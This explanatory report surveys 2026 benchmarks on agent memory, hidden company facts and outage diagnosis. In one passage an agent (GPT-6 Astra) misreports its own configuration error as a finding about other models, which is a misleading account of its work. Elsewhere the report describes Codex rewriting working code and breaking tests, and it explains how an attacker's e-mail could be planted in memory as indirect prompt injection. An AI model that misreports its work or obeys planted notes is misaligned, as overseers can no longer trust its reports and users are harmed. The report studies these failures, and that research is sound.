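Most benchmarks of long-term memory test a model with questions about a long history. LoCoMo (2024) uses conversations spread over many sessions. LongMemEval uses histories of about 115,000 tokens and includes questions about facts that changed, while BEAM uses conversations of up to 10 million tokens. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that all three score answers rather than actions. Its own test, MERIT, puts the agent in a simulated world and checks the state of that world afterwards, so an agent fails if it recalls the latest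 value but acts on an old one.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) built *LongMemEval-V2*, the benchmark closest to operational context, to test whether memory can make an agent resemble an experienced colleague. They recorded agents working on customised websites, including a shop's administration pages and ServiceNow, a program companies use to handle IT requests, and wrote 451 questions by hand from the recordings. A memory system goes through 100 or about 500 past sessions, up to 115 million tokens in all, and selects material for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer from. The questions are specific enough that the best model without the recordings got only 14% right.

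A conventional search for similar passages, with added notes on each session, scored 48.5%. Codex, which treated the recordings as files and searched them with its own commands, scored 69.3%, and a version with instructions and helper programs scored 72.5%. The conventional search took a fraction of a second per question, while the improved Codex took around two minutes. An agent could wait two minutes before restarting a billing server, but not before every step of its work.

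Wu and colleagues also gave Codex only the sessions that contained the answer and had it answer directly. This removed most of the difficulty of searching.

| What the question is about | Improved Codex searching 100 sessions | Codex given the right sessions |
|---|---|---|
| What pages and settings look like | 82% | 99% |
| How actions change the system | 72% | 95% |
| The steps of a common task | 73% | 82% |
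| Recurring local problems ("gotchas") | 48% | 52% |

The two columns come from somewhat different set-ups, since a weaker model wrote the final answers in the first. Even so, having the right records barely helped with gotchas, shown in the last row. Each of these questions is a message and a screenshot from an inexperienced colleague who has run into trouble, and the difficulty seems to be recognising which past event explains the present one. The rule about the billing service is also a gotcha. Judging by the scores, there were only about 29 gotcha questions, so this is weak evidence. The tests also used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from early 2026, and stronger models may since have closed much of the gap.

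### Updating a fact that has changed

Suppose the company replaces its billing software in January with a version that staff can restart at any time, but nobody deletes the old rule. The agent would then put off urgent security updates for no reason.

Instruction files often go out of date. In the company repositories that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after they were added. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories, which found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its files for agents listed version 18 for another 13 days.

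Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. They asked Claude Code and Codex, running on models from autumn 2026, to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

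Xu and Wu's explanation is that developers train models to give instructions more weight than tool output, so that malicious text in a web page can't take control of an agent. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction but the code as output from a file-reading tool. As a remedy, they tested adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and no longer rewrote working code.

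This is an impressive result for one sentence, but the file was the outdated side in all 40 projects. A team that has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old code would want the opposite instruction. The sentence also wouldn't help with the billing rule, since the project's code may contain nothing that contradicts the rule.

Memory stores have a related problem, which is that an outdated note still matches the search. *PACMI* points out that such a note can remain highly relevant to a question, so the software keeps retrieving it. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) estimates the damage with a simple formula:

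P(pass) = (1 − π) × 0.758 + π × 0.060

Here π is the share of questions for which a system retrieves a harmful outdated note. Systems passed 75.8% of questions when they retrieved no such note and 6.0% when they did. For Mem0, π was 0.27, which gives a predicted pass rate of 57%. For one version of the paper's own system, π was 0.08, which gives 70%. The predicted difference of 13 points is close to the actual difference of 12. The formula assumes that outdated notes cause the entire drop in the pass rate, but the questions for which systems retrieve them may also be harder in other ways. Even without outdated notes, a system would fail about a quarter of the questions.

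In those cases the right answer at least exists somewhere in the store. Noticing that a fact has lapsed is harder when nobody has said so, as with the billing rule. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STALE*, with 400 scenarios from everyday life. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario includes a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that takes the old fact for granted (a maintenance plan for the daily bike ride), and a request that depends on the new situation without mentioning it (a plan for this week's commute).

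| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% |

Scores differ more between companies than between model generations. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-5.4 nano from March 2026, scored about the same, although Chao and colleagues had to shorten the histories for the older one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a month before GPT-5.4 and scored more than three times as high. All these models are now several releases old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents of December 2026 perform.

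When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, Gemini identified the change 92% of the time if asked directly. When a request assumed the old fact still held, it flagged the error only 30% of the time. These figures fell to 69% and 14% when the change affected the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg affects cycling. An agent like this might correctly answer that the billing rule has lapsed, then help plan next month's updates as if the rule still applied. People would probably fail some of the scenarios too, such as one in which a scorpion in the user's boot is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland.

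Chao and colleagues also built a memory system, CUPMEM. When it stores a new fact, it looks for old notes the fact might affect and marks them as outdated. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68%, above Gemini's. They designed both the test and the system, and the system did much worse on requests that didn't mention the old fact. Still, an old, weak model improved this much without further training, so at least part of the problem is in how memory software works. Larger models alone may not fix it, since *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) cites the ConflictBank test, in which larger models could be more easily swayed by conflicting evidence.

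The alternative is to check regularly for outdated statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had an agent audit his documentation and compared its findings with 47 outdated statements he knew of and 20 errors he had planted. A single audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known outdated statements, and at least 93% of its findings were correct. The test probably overstates slightly how much an audit finds, since an earlier audit had already found 22 of the 47. A long-serving colleague who hears about the new billing software may drop the old rule without any audit, but people also keep following rules after the reasons for them are gone.

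### Learning a skill through practice

Someone who has installed updates on the billing server twenty times knows not only the rule about the last day of the month but also roughly how long a restart takes and which warnings they can ignore. A note can record some of this, such as the order of the steps, and LongMemEval-V2 tests whether an agent can recover those steps from past sessions. But an agent that can answer questions about the steps may still carry them out badly. Another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, tests whether an agent picks up new patterns from its history. *CMI-Mem* (2026) notes that some of MemoryAgentBench's other questions count an answer as correct only if it matches a false fact planted in the history. A model that relies on its own knowledge loses points on those questions even if its memory works perfectly.

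Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran a small test of whether written lessons improve an agent's behaviour. Over six weeks he logged 118 failures by his agents, and after many of them he added a rule or an automatic check. He then recreated five of the failures, with and without the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those it avoided the original mistake with or without the fix. In the fourth, it failed to update a number in the documentation after adding something new whenever he removed the check. In another comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept overestimating how long routine jobs take, even after he gave it a written rule about this.

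These results come from only three runs per condition in one person's repository. They fit the idea that better models make lessons about general skill unnecessary, but that facts still have to be kept current. Outdated documentation was the largest category of failure in his log, with 48 of the 118, although he found 35 of those in a single day of audits. Each time he added a check for one kind of outdated statement, another kind appeared within nine days.

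### Permissions, privacy and planted notes

More capable models don't change who is allowed to read what. If the engineer made the remark in a private channel, the company has to decide whether the agent should see everything else in that channel too. Memory stores make access harder to control because they copy facts out of the systems that restricted who could read them. A note from a conversation about someone's sick leave could turn up weeks later in a colleague's session. Larsen and Moghaddam list controlling who can read each page as one of the unsolved problems with their shared files. Further training makes access even harder to control, because everyone who uses the model uses the same weights, so the company can't withdraw one fact from one reader.

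Memory can also give false statements authority they didn't have before. Suppose an attacker sends an e-mail claiming that staff may now restart the billing service at any time. An agent that reads it through a tool should treat it as a claim by a stranger. But if the software turns it into a note or compiles it into the company's shared pages, later sessions may receive it as company knowledge. Larsen and Moghaddam consider this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the most serious risk of its type in their design. Hermes, one of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, scans instruction files for suspicious patterns and blocks any file that contains one, but a plausible sentence about billing probably wouldn't match any of the patterns.

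Keeping the source of every note helps because an agent can then check who said something and when. Another defence is to have a person approve changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agents may add log entries on their own but need his explicit consent to change a rule. But he also cites a finding that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. Some of those approvals are probably automatic, and even a careful reviewer can't tell a false note about the billing service from a true one without knowing how the service works.

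## Can agents work out facts that no document states?

Agents can work out some of these facts. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on the records of an invented company. In September 2026, the best agent was right in three quarters of its attempts at questions that depended on such facts. Agents did best when someone had mentioned the fact on a recorded call. They nearly always failed when only a date showed which of several similar records was the right one.

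### An invented company with known answers

Researchers can seldom test agents on a real company's records, because companies keep them private. The few that reach the market are expensive. Google's winning bid for the internal e-mails, chat messages, spreadsheets and calendars of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines was $10 million. Such archives are also often fragmented, as Zeng, Dai and colleagues point out in *MiniCorp* (2026), and may lack the information needed to reconstruct a decision, such as what each person knew at the time. If a question depends on a fact nobody wrote down, there may be no one left to confirm the answer.

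An invented company avoids these problems because its makers can know every fact about it. In Era by Eon, a program generates the company from a short specification, which includes its industry and size, and a seed number that determines every random choice. The company in the test sells financial technology to other businesses. It has 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded sales calls, 9,880 items of engineering work and 2,367 documents. Agents read these records through simulated versions of Salesforce (sales), Zendesk (support), Gong (recorded calls) and other products, which have the same interfaces as the real ones, including Model Context Protocol servers. The agents can't change anything and have no colleagues to ask. Code writes all the records and computes the answers, so no language model can introduce errors into either.

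*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), the first paper by Gruenbaum and colleagues, tested nine models on 33 questions whose rules were stated in the question or in a document. One question asks what percentage of customers in each size class have an open urgent support ticket. The models gave 891 answers in total, and the best model was right 76.8% of the time. On average, the models got 92.6% right when they only had to select records that met a condition, but 3.7% when each search depended on the result of the one before.

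Letting agents run code removed most of this difficulty, because a short script can follow a long chain of searches or read thousands of records. On 27 new questions, GPT-6 Astra got 8 right without code and 24 with it. With code, the four strongest of six models got between 22 and 25 right. These scores were too close to tell strong agents apart, so the team wrote eight more questions that depend on hidden facts.

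### A discount that isn't in the contract

For one of the eight questions, the agent must determine what service credit a customer, Dovewood Analytics, is "actually owed" on its current contract. A service credit is a discount that a supplier gives when its service falls short of what it promised. The agent must get the percentage, the first month it applies, and the number of months from then until the contract ends all right.

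The only Dovewood contract in Salesforce runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024 and shows a service credit of 0%. An agent that relies on this contract alone gets the question wrong. There are also 23 recorded calls with Dovewood in Gong. At the end of the call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson managing the account promises a credit that she says isn't in the paperwork yet. Dovewood will get five percentage points for each month of the contract in which it has had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15, starting from the first such month. She gives no dates or total.

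For those, the agent needs Zendesk, which holds eleven tickets from Dovewood. Four are urgent, and they date from 6 December 2023, 1 March 2024, 31 May 2024 and 18 September 2024. Four different months therefore count:

credit = min(4 × 5, 15) = 15%

The credit starts in December 2023 and covers ten months, counting both that December and the following September, when the contract ends.

An experienced colleague might dispute this answer, because whether a salesperson's promise on a call binds the company depends on the contract and on who is allowed to change it. They might ask the legal department before telling Dovewood that it is owed 15%. The question tests whether an agent can find and apply the promise, but not whether it knows whose approval is needed.

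### Results on the eight questions

Each of the six models ran in two programs, one that could execute code and one that couldn't, which makes twelve agents. Each agent tried each question three times, for 36 runs per question.

| Question | Where the clue is | Correct runs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left a customer's company? | A remark on a call | 21 |
| Why did a customer drop a planned purchase? | A remark on a call | 13 |
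| Which planned feature was a lost deal waiting for? | A remark on a call | 10 |
| What service credit is a customer owed? | A remark on a call | 10 |
| How much is a salesperson expected to sell, by the company's own method? | The figures in an old report | 12 |
| Two systems give different amounts for a deal. Which one counts? | A field that names the system of record | 7 |
| Which renewal offer did a customer sign? | The date on which each offer expired | 1 |
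| Which engineer has the most unfinished roadmap work? | The date on which one of two projects stopped changing | 0 |

The rule is least hidden in the four questions with a remark, because someone states it aloud. The agent has to find that one remark among thousands of calls and apply it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, without code, did so in all twelve of its runs. The paper concludes that every agent found the rule at least some of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered none of these four questions correctly in either program.

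The question about the old report requires more inference. The report lists a salesperson's deals and how much of each the company was counting on, but not the method used to calculate those amounts. The agent has to infer the method from the figures and apply it to today's deals, much as a new employee would after inheriting a spreadsheet without an explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra managed this in all twelve of their runs, and no other model did in any run.

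The twelve agents answered the last two questions correctly in one of 72 runs. The abstract gives the total as 84, but twelve agents with three runs on each of two questions make 72. The correct run came from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weakest models tested, so it may have been a lucky guess.

| Model | Stated rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) |
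|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 matched Fable 5.1 on questions with stated rules but got only a quarter of the runs that depended on a hidden fact right. Skill at processing a company's data therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can find out facts the data doesn't contain.

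### Why agents stopped early

The two best agents, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, searched least on the renewal and roadmap questions, where they did worst. They averaged between 7 and 17 tool calls on these, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. They also never declined to answer these two questions. On the other six, Astra was right in 25 of its 36 runs, declined to answer in 10, and failed in some other way in one. So it could usually tell when it hadn't found the answer, except on the two questions where it always failed. Gruenbaum and colleagues count declining as a failure, but in a real company it would do much less harm than a confident mistake, because someone would know to help.

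Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that the agents read the record the question pointed to, found a plausible value and stopped. They can't confirm this because their result files don't contain the agents' answers or calls, but the explanation fits the questions. An agent that looks up unfinished roadmap work in the old project will find engineers with unfinished work, and nothing in the question indicates that a newer project exists. In the question about conflicting amounts, by contrast, the disagreement between two systems is explicit, and Fable 5.1 found the field that resolves it in all six of its runs.

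Code didn't help because the agents had no trouble reading the records. A script can count the unfinished work in both projects within seconds, but the agent still has to work out which project the company uses. Code might even hide a clue, since the agent sees only what its script prints. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse with code than without it, though a difference of three runs out of 24 could easily be chance.

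An employee who was there when the roadmap moved would remember it and wouldn't have to deduce any of this. Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as a handful of facts that an employee learns in the first weeks, and propose giving agents a written list of them. If that worked, a page of notes would remove this part of the human advantage, as long as someone kept it up to date.

### Limits of the test

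Eight questions about one invented company are a small basis for any conclusion. Each agent had 24 runs, three per question, and the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1's 18 correct runs is 55% to 88%. That interval is too narrow for predicting how agents would do on other hidden facts, because three attempts at one question give less information than one attempt at each of three questions. Gruenbaum and colleagues generated a second company from another seed but haven't tested agents on it. They also work at Eon, which built the benchmark, so they have an interest in showing that it finds weaknesses other tests miss.

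Nobody has measured how people would do on the eight questions, so the results show that agents lack certain knowledge but not how large a person's advantage is. An outsider with the same records might also pick the old roadmap project. Someone who had worked at such a company for years would do better from memory, but the company is invented, so there is no such person to test.

The test is easier than real work in some ways. The remark always comes at the very end of an unrelated call, in the same words for every generated company, so a model could learn to spot it. The test is also harder in that the obvious record gives the wrong answer to the chosen questions, whereas in most companies that record is usually right. One of the answers is debatable because it depends on the assumption that the customer signed the only renewal offer still valid that day, but real salespeople sometimes honour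 a price after it has expired.

The benchmark also requires that the records contain enough evidence for exactly one answer, so it can't include facts that left no trace, such as the head of legal's phone call in the claims_old example. An agent that answered all eight questions correctly would not know about that call.

MiniCorp, a simulated office in which agents run an e-commerce company together, could support a richer test. The economics of its market come partly from the computer game Capitalism II. The simulator saves the agents' messages and decisions and the information available at the time. Researchers can also replay events from an earlier point with a different decision, which no real archive allows. Zeng and colleagues built it to study companies run by agents and to produce training data, but another researcher could use it to ask why the company made a choice and check the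 answer against the log. But agents in the simulator leave a record of everything they discuss, while people settle much of their business in conversations that no system saves.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The test covers two OpenAI models released less than two months apart, which gives a first hint of a trend. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July 2026. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates Astra's launch to 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol turns "messy context" from tools such as Slack and Google Drive into work that people can share.

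Over both programs, Sol answered 3 of its 48 hidden-fact runs correctly and Astra answered 25. With code, they scored almost the same on questions with stated rules, 22 and 24 out of 27. Astra's advantage was therefore mostly in finding hidden facts, although both models scored near the maximum on the other questions, which left little room for a difference.

Astra failed much less often than Sol on some questions, which is evidence that people's advantage isn't durable in the strictest sense. On the four questions with a remark on a call, Astra was right in 18 of 24 runs and Sol in 3. On the question about the old report, Astra was right every time and Sol never was. But on the other three questions, about conflicting amounts, the renewal and the roadmap, Astra did little better than Sol, with one correct run in 18 against none. With only two models from one company, and only three questions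 that Astra mostly failed, these results can't establish a trend in what models can do or a limit to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer versions of their best models since September.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

Most benchmarks wouldn't detect progress of this kind, because they give the agent everything it needs. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a piece of work is for someone who already has the goal, the materials and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from others.

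One of their examples is a human resources employee who has to determine the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the right dates may depend on information from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. The sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. Designing a clinical trial for a new drug is hard both in this way and technically, while solving an engineering problem from a complete specification is only technically hard.

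Barres and colleagues draw on organisation theory, including Friedrich Hayek's work on dispersed knowledge, to divide the conditions that create organisational difficulty into six dimensions. They then count how many of 522 prominent benchmarks are described as including each dimension in their tasks, environment or grading, and not only in the discussion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Benchmarks that claim it |
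|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the work depends on other activities | 19 |
| Information structure | Where the necessary knowledge is, and whether sources agree | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | 27 |
| Temporal structure | When, and in what order, things have to happen | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether those involved want the same thing, and what they gain or lose | 44 |
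| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | 45 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) are presented as covering any of the six dimensions, and about half of those, just one. Coverage within each dimension is also narrow. Only four benchmarks involve knowledge that colleagues hold, and two involve tacit knowledge. All 27 that cover authority rely on formal authority, most often a written policy, and none covers cases where someone without the title effectively decides because they know the most. But the gap is closing. Only one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 was presented as covering any of the six, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026.

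These figures describe what benchmarks test, so they are not evidence that agents perform badly. The counts are also approximate, because Barres and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label each benchmark from its paper and support every label with a quotation. They will have missed features that a paper doesn't mention. Barres and Barton work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and tests and would benefit if developers decided they needed new benchmarks. Their two co-authors are at Copenhagen Business School.

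Under this scheme, Era by Eon tests almost only information structure. Its agents don't need anyone's approval, nobody withholds information from them, and the records don't change while they work.

### Scores when the context is supplied

Current scores don't show agents doing well on benchmarks that supply context and badly on those that don't, which is the pattern we would expect if missing context were the main thing holding them back.

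OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) consists of tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, which take an experienced professional seven hours on average. In updated results, graders judged the best model's work to be at least as good as an industry expert's in roughly 74% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests newer models on the same tasks but compares them only with each other, not with people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, against 1600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the usual Elo scale, this means graders would prefer Opus's work over DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

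One of the tasks shows how much context the prompts contain. The agent has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing where everyone stands and what equipment they need. The prompt states that the drummer wants a loudspeaker at about the 10 o'clock position, that the bass player likes a microphone for occasional banter, and that the singers want to hear themselves through the stage monitors as well as their earpieces. The band's sound technician would know this from working with them. Because the prompt supplies these details, the task tests whether the agent can draw a clear and accurate plan.

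The Remote Labor Index supplies the context too, but agents score far lower. It consists of 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including 3D models, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that each project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, and that the designers left out work that requires direct contact with the client. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered the update in July, gave the second figure as 16.1%.)

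Lack of context can explain little of the failure on the other 84%. Scale Labs examined failures by earlier agents and found poor-quality work in 45.6% of them, incomplete work in 35.7%, faulty files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, with some projects failing in more than one way. In one of the newer examples, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, which knowing the client better wouldn't have fixed.

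Barres and colleagues class both benchmarks as technically hard but organisationally easy, since the agent works alone with materials it already has. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly consider the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents can do a whole job, though they expect better scores to go along with more useful AI.

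### Scores when agents have to find the context

TheAgentCompany, from 2024, was an early attempt at a benchmark that withholds some of the context from the agent. The agent works as an employee of a simulated software company and has to deal with simulated colleagues. In one task, it has to persuade a colleague to reduce a request. Among the prominent benchmarks that Barres and colleagues examined, only TheAgentCompany and one other involve work that depends on colleagues in an organisation. The original results come from 2024 models, so they can't show how current agents perform on this sort of work.

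In a more recent test, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context as Epoch's staff do, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. It had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newer models didn't meet the standard for employees either.

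The failures that Hong and colleagues describe mostly look like poor judgment, even though the models had to find the context themselves. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. A competent researcher who was new to Epoch would probably have caught the mistake. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is harder to classify. The model had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but didn't pick up from them what Epoch's designer knew.

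### Explanations other than context

These scores can't be ranked against each other, because the tests differ in much more than context. Epoch's 65% includes credit for partly successful work. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit, and by that standard the models would score zero on Epoch's tasks. Many of the freelance projects also require an agent to operate 3D, video or audio software by sight, which the Center for AI Safety names among the weakest skills of current agents. Project length may explain little of the difference, since agents succeed about as often on the Remote Labor Index's long projects as on its short ones. The tests also used different models, with different limits on time and money.

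The best-controlled comparison is within Era by Eon, which uses the same company, tools and models for questions whose rules are stated and questions that require finding a hidden fact. With code, Fable 5.1 got 93% of the stated-rule questions right and 63% of the hidden-fact questions, while Sonnet 5 got 93% and 25%. However, the two sets differ in more than context. The hidden-fact questions often combine records from several systems, and the obvious answer to each is wrong by design.

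A better experiment would give an agent the same task twice and change only the context. Barres and colleagues recommend this approach, and Barres used a version of it in τ²-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark. Agents succeeded much less often when they had to guide a user through a repair than when they could do everything themselves. The equivalent for hidden facts would be to test agents with and without the written list that Gruenbaum and colleagues propose. The "gotcha" questions in LongMemEval-V2 suggest that having the right records may not be enough, but a list of facts such as which project holds the roadmap would leave an agent much less to work out than old sessions would.

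## Can agents tell what is happening in a live system?

In test systems, agents can now usually work out what has gone wrong and repair it. By October 2026, two products had repaired every fault in one such test. Anthropic and Google also have agents investigate failures in their own systems, although a person usually approves the more serious repairs. These agents tend not to know a system's history, such as which oddities are harmless and what caused the same symptoms last time.

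### From alert to repair

The response to an outage usually begins with an alert, an automatic message that some measurement has crossed a limit. The engineer on call then gathers evidence from metrics (measurements over time, such as the share of requests that fail), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of a single request from one program to the next). The engineer uses this evidence to form and test a hypothesis about the root cause, the fault that set off the rest. Often the engineer first gets the service working again, perhaps by returning to the previous version, and corrects the underlying fault later.

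SREGym, a benchmark by Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), includes a typical example. In an online shop made up of many small programs, every program is running, but requests to the shopping cart are failing because the shop's front end has lost the setting that holds the cart's address. The program that runs the product catalogue is also short of memory, which is unrelated to the failure. Clark and colleagues report that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the catalogue's low memory limit, changed it, and never checked the cart's address. Codex, running on GPT-5.4, followed the failing requests back to the front end and restored the missing setting.

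| Step | What live data show in the shop | What only history could add |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Cart requests are failing | Whether this alert often fires for no reason |
| Evidence | All programs are running, but calls to the cart fail | Which measurements the staff have learned to distrust |
| Hypothesis | Too little memory, or a missing address | Whether the catalogue has always run with so little memory |
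| Root cause | The front end has no address for the cart | Who removed the address, and whether they meant to |
| Repair | Restoring the address brings the cart back | Whose approval the change needs, and what happened the last time someone made it |

Live data were enough to repair the shop. In a real company, an agent could also find some of the history in stored records. Last month's metrics would show whether the memory limit was new, and an agent can search them faster than a person can. The reason someone removed the address is harder to recover if they never wrote it down.

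### Benchmarks with injected faults

SREGym has 90 problems like this one. In each, the researchers introduce a fault into working software, such as a small social network or a hotel booking service. The agent can read logs, metrics and traces and change the system with ordinary commands. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist of nine questions. It then submits a repair, and a program tests whether the system has recovered. The grading model agreed with a human expert on 95% of 100 sampled diagnoses.

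In half the runs, the researchers added distractions, such as short network delays unrelated to the fault. The first three columns of figures below are for runs without distractions.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
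| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

With and without distractions, diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. These figures are from the November 2026 version of the paper, but the models date from early in the year. (In the May version, the lowest rates were 38.9% for diagnosis and 57.3% for repair.)

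After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time, either by applying a standard remedy for the symptom or by trying one thing after another until the system recovered. This is harmless in a benchmark but could be expensive in a company. Restarts made up a large share of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made, and restarting the billing server on the last day of the month would bill some customers twice.

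All the agents also tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they saw. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit the distraction it was already investigating. Agents searching business records for hidden facts seem to stop early in a similar way.

Agents scored lower on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without distractions, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28% of these, compared with 61% of the problems taken from older benchmarks. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally failed to read data. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed checking the disk. Knowing the company wouldn't have helped much, because a good engineer from anywhere would have thought of the disk.

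Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), released in May, tests diagnosis only. Its 59 tasks use saved snapshots of incidents, so the agent can read the evidence but can't try something and watch how the system responds. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. The scoring is strict:

score = 0 if the agent misses any root cause; otherwise, correct causes named ÷ all causes named

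An agent that finds the only root cause but also blames something else scores 0.5, so Opus's 47% is not the share of incidents it solved. Some of the deductions are debatable. An agent loses points for also naming the program the testers used to create the fault, even though that program did cause the trouble. Longer investigations didn't help. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

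*ORCA-Bench* is larger, with 1,079 tasks, and its tasks are more like real requests for help. Gong, Choi and colleagues ran an online shop made of 19 programs for six days and collected more than 50 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces. Some tasks begin with a precise report of which service is failing, others with only a complaint that users are having trouble with the site. Some have no fault, to test whether the agent notices that nothing is wrong. The best of five models identified every root cause in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty and in 10% of the hardest, vaguest cases. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of its investigations.

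Part of the difficulty with vague reports is artificial, because an engineer could ask the person complaining which page had failed. Removing the source code lowered every model's accuracy, by 9 to 16 percentage points. This result is more useful for the question of access, because the incidents and models stayed the same and only the agent's access changed. Most of the researchers work at Traversal, which sells a product for investigating outages, so they have an interest in showing that general-purpose models aren't enough.

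### Perfect scores in October

The next reported results were much higher. On 15 October 2026, Cognition launched a version of its coding agent, Devin, for handling outages. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that it reached 100% on SREGym, diagnosing and repairing every fault in the same run. The charts show that the test was SREGym-Lite, a selection of 17 faults. Cognition ran the evaluation itself, but a rival product, CloudThinker, also has a score of 100% on the public leaderboard.

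Seventeen faults are too few to show that an agent almost never fails. An agent that repairs 90% of such faults would still have about a one-in-six chance of repairing all 17 in a random sample (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). The 100% also isn't comparable with Claude Code's 61% on the full set, because that set included harder kinds of failure.

Still, scores on the smaller set rose quickly. The best published scores were 45% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.5% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 100% in Devin Oncall. The models ran in different products, so some of the improvement may come from the software around them. Devin Oncall, for instance, uses a second agent to check the first one's reasoning for mistakes such as confusing a trigger with the underlying problem.

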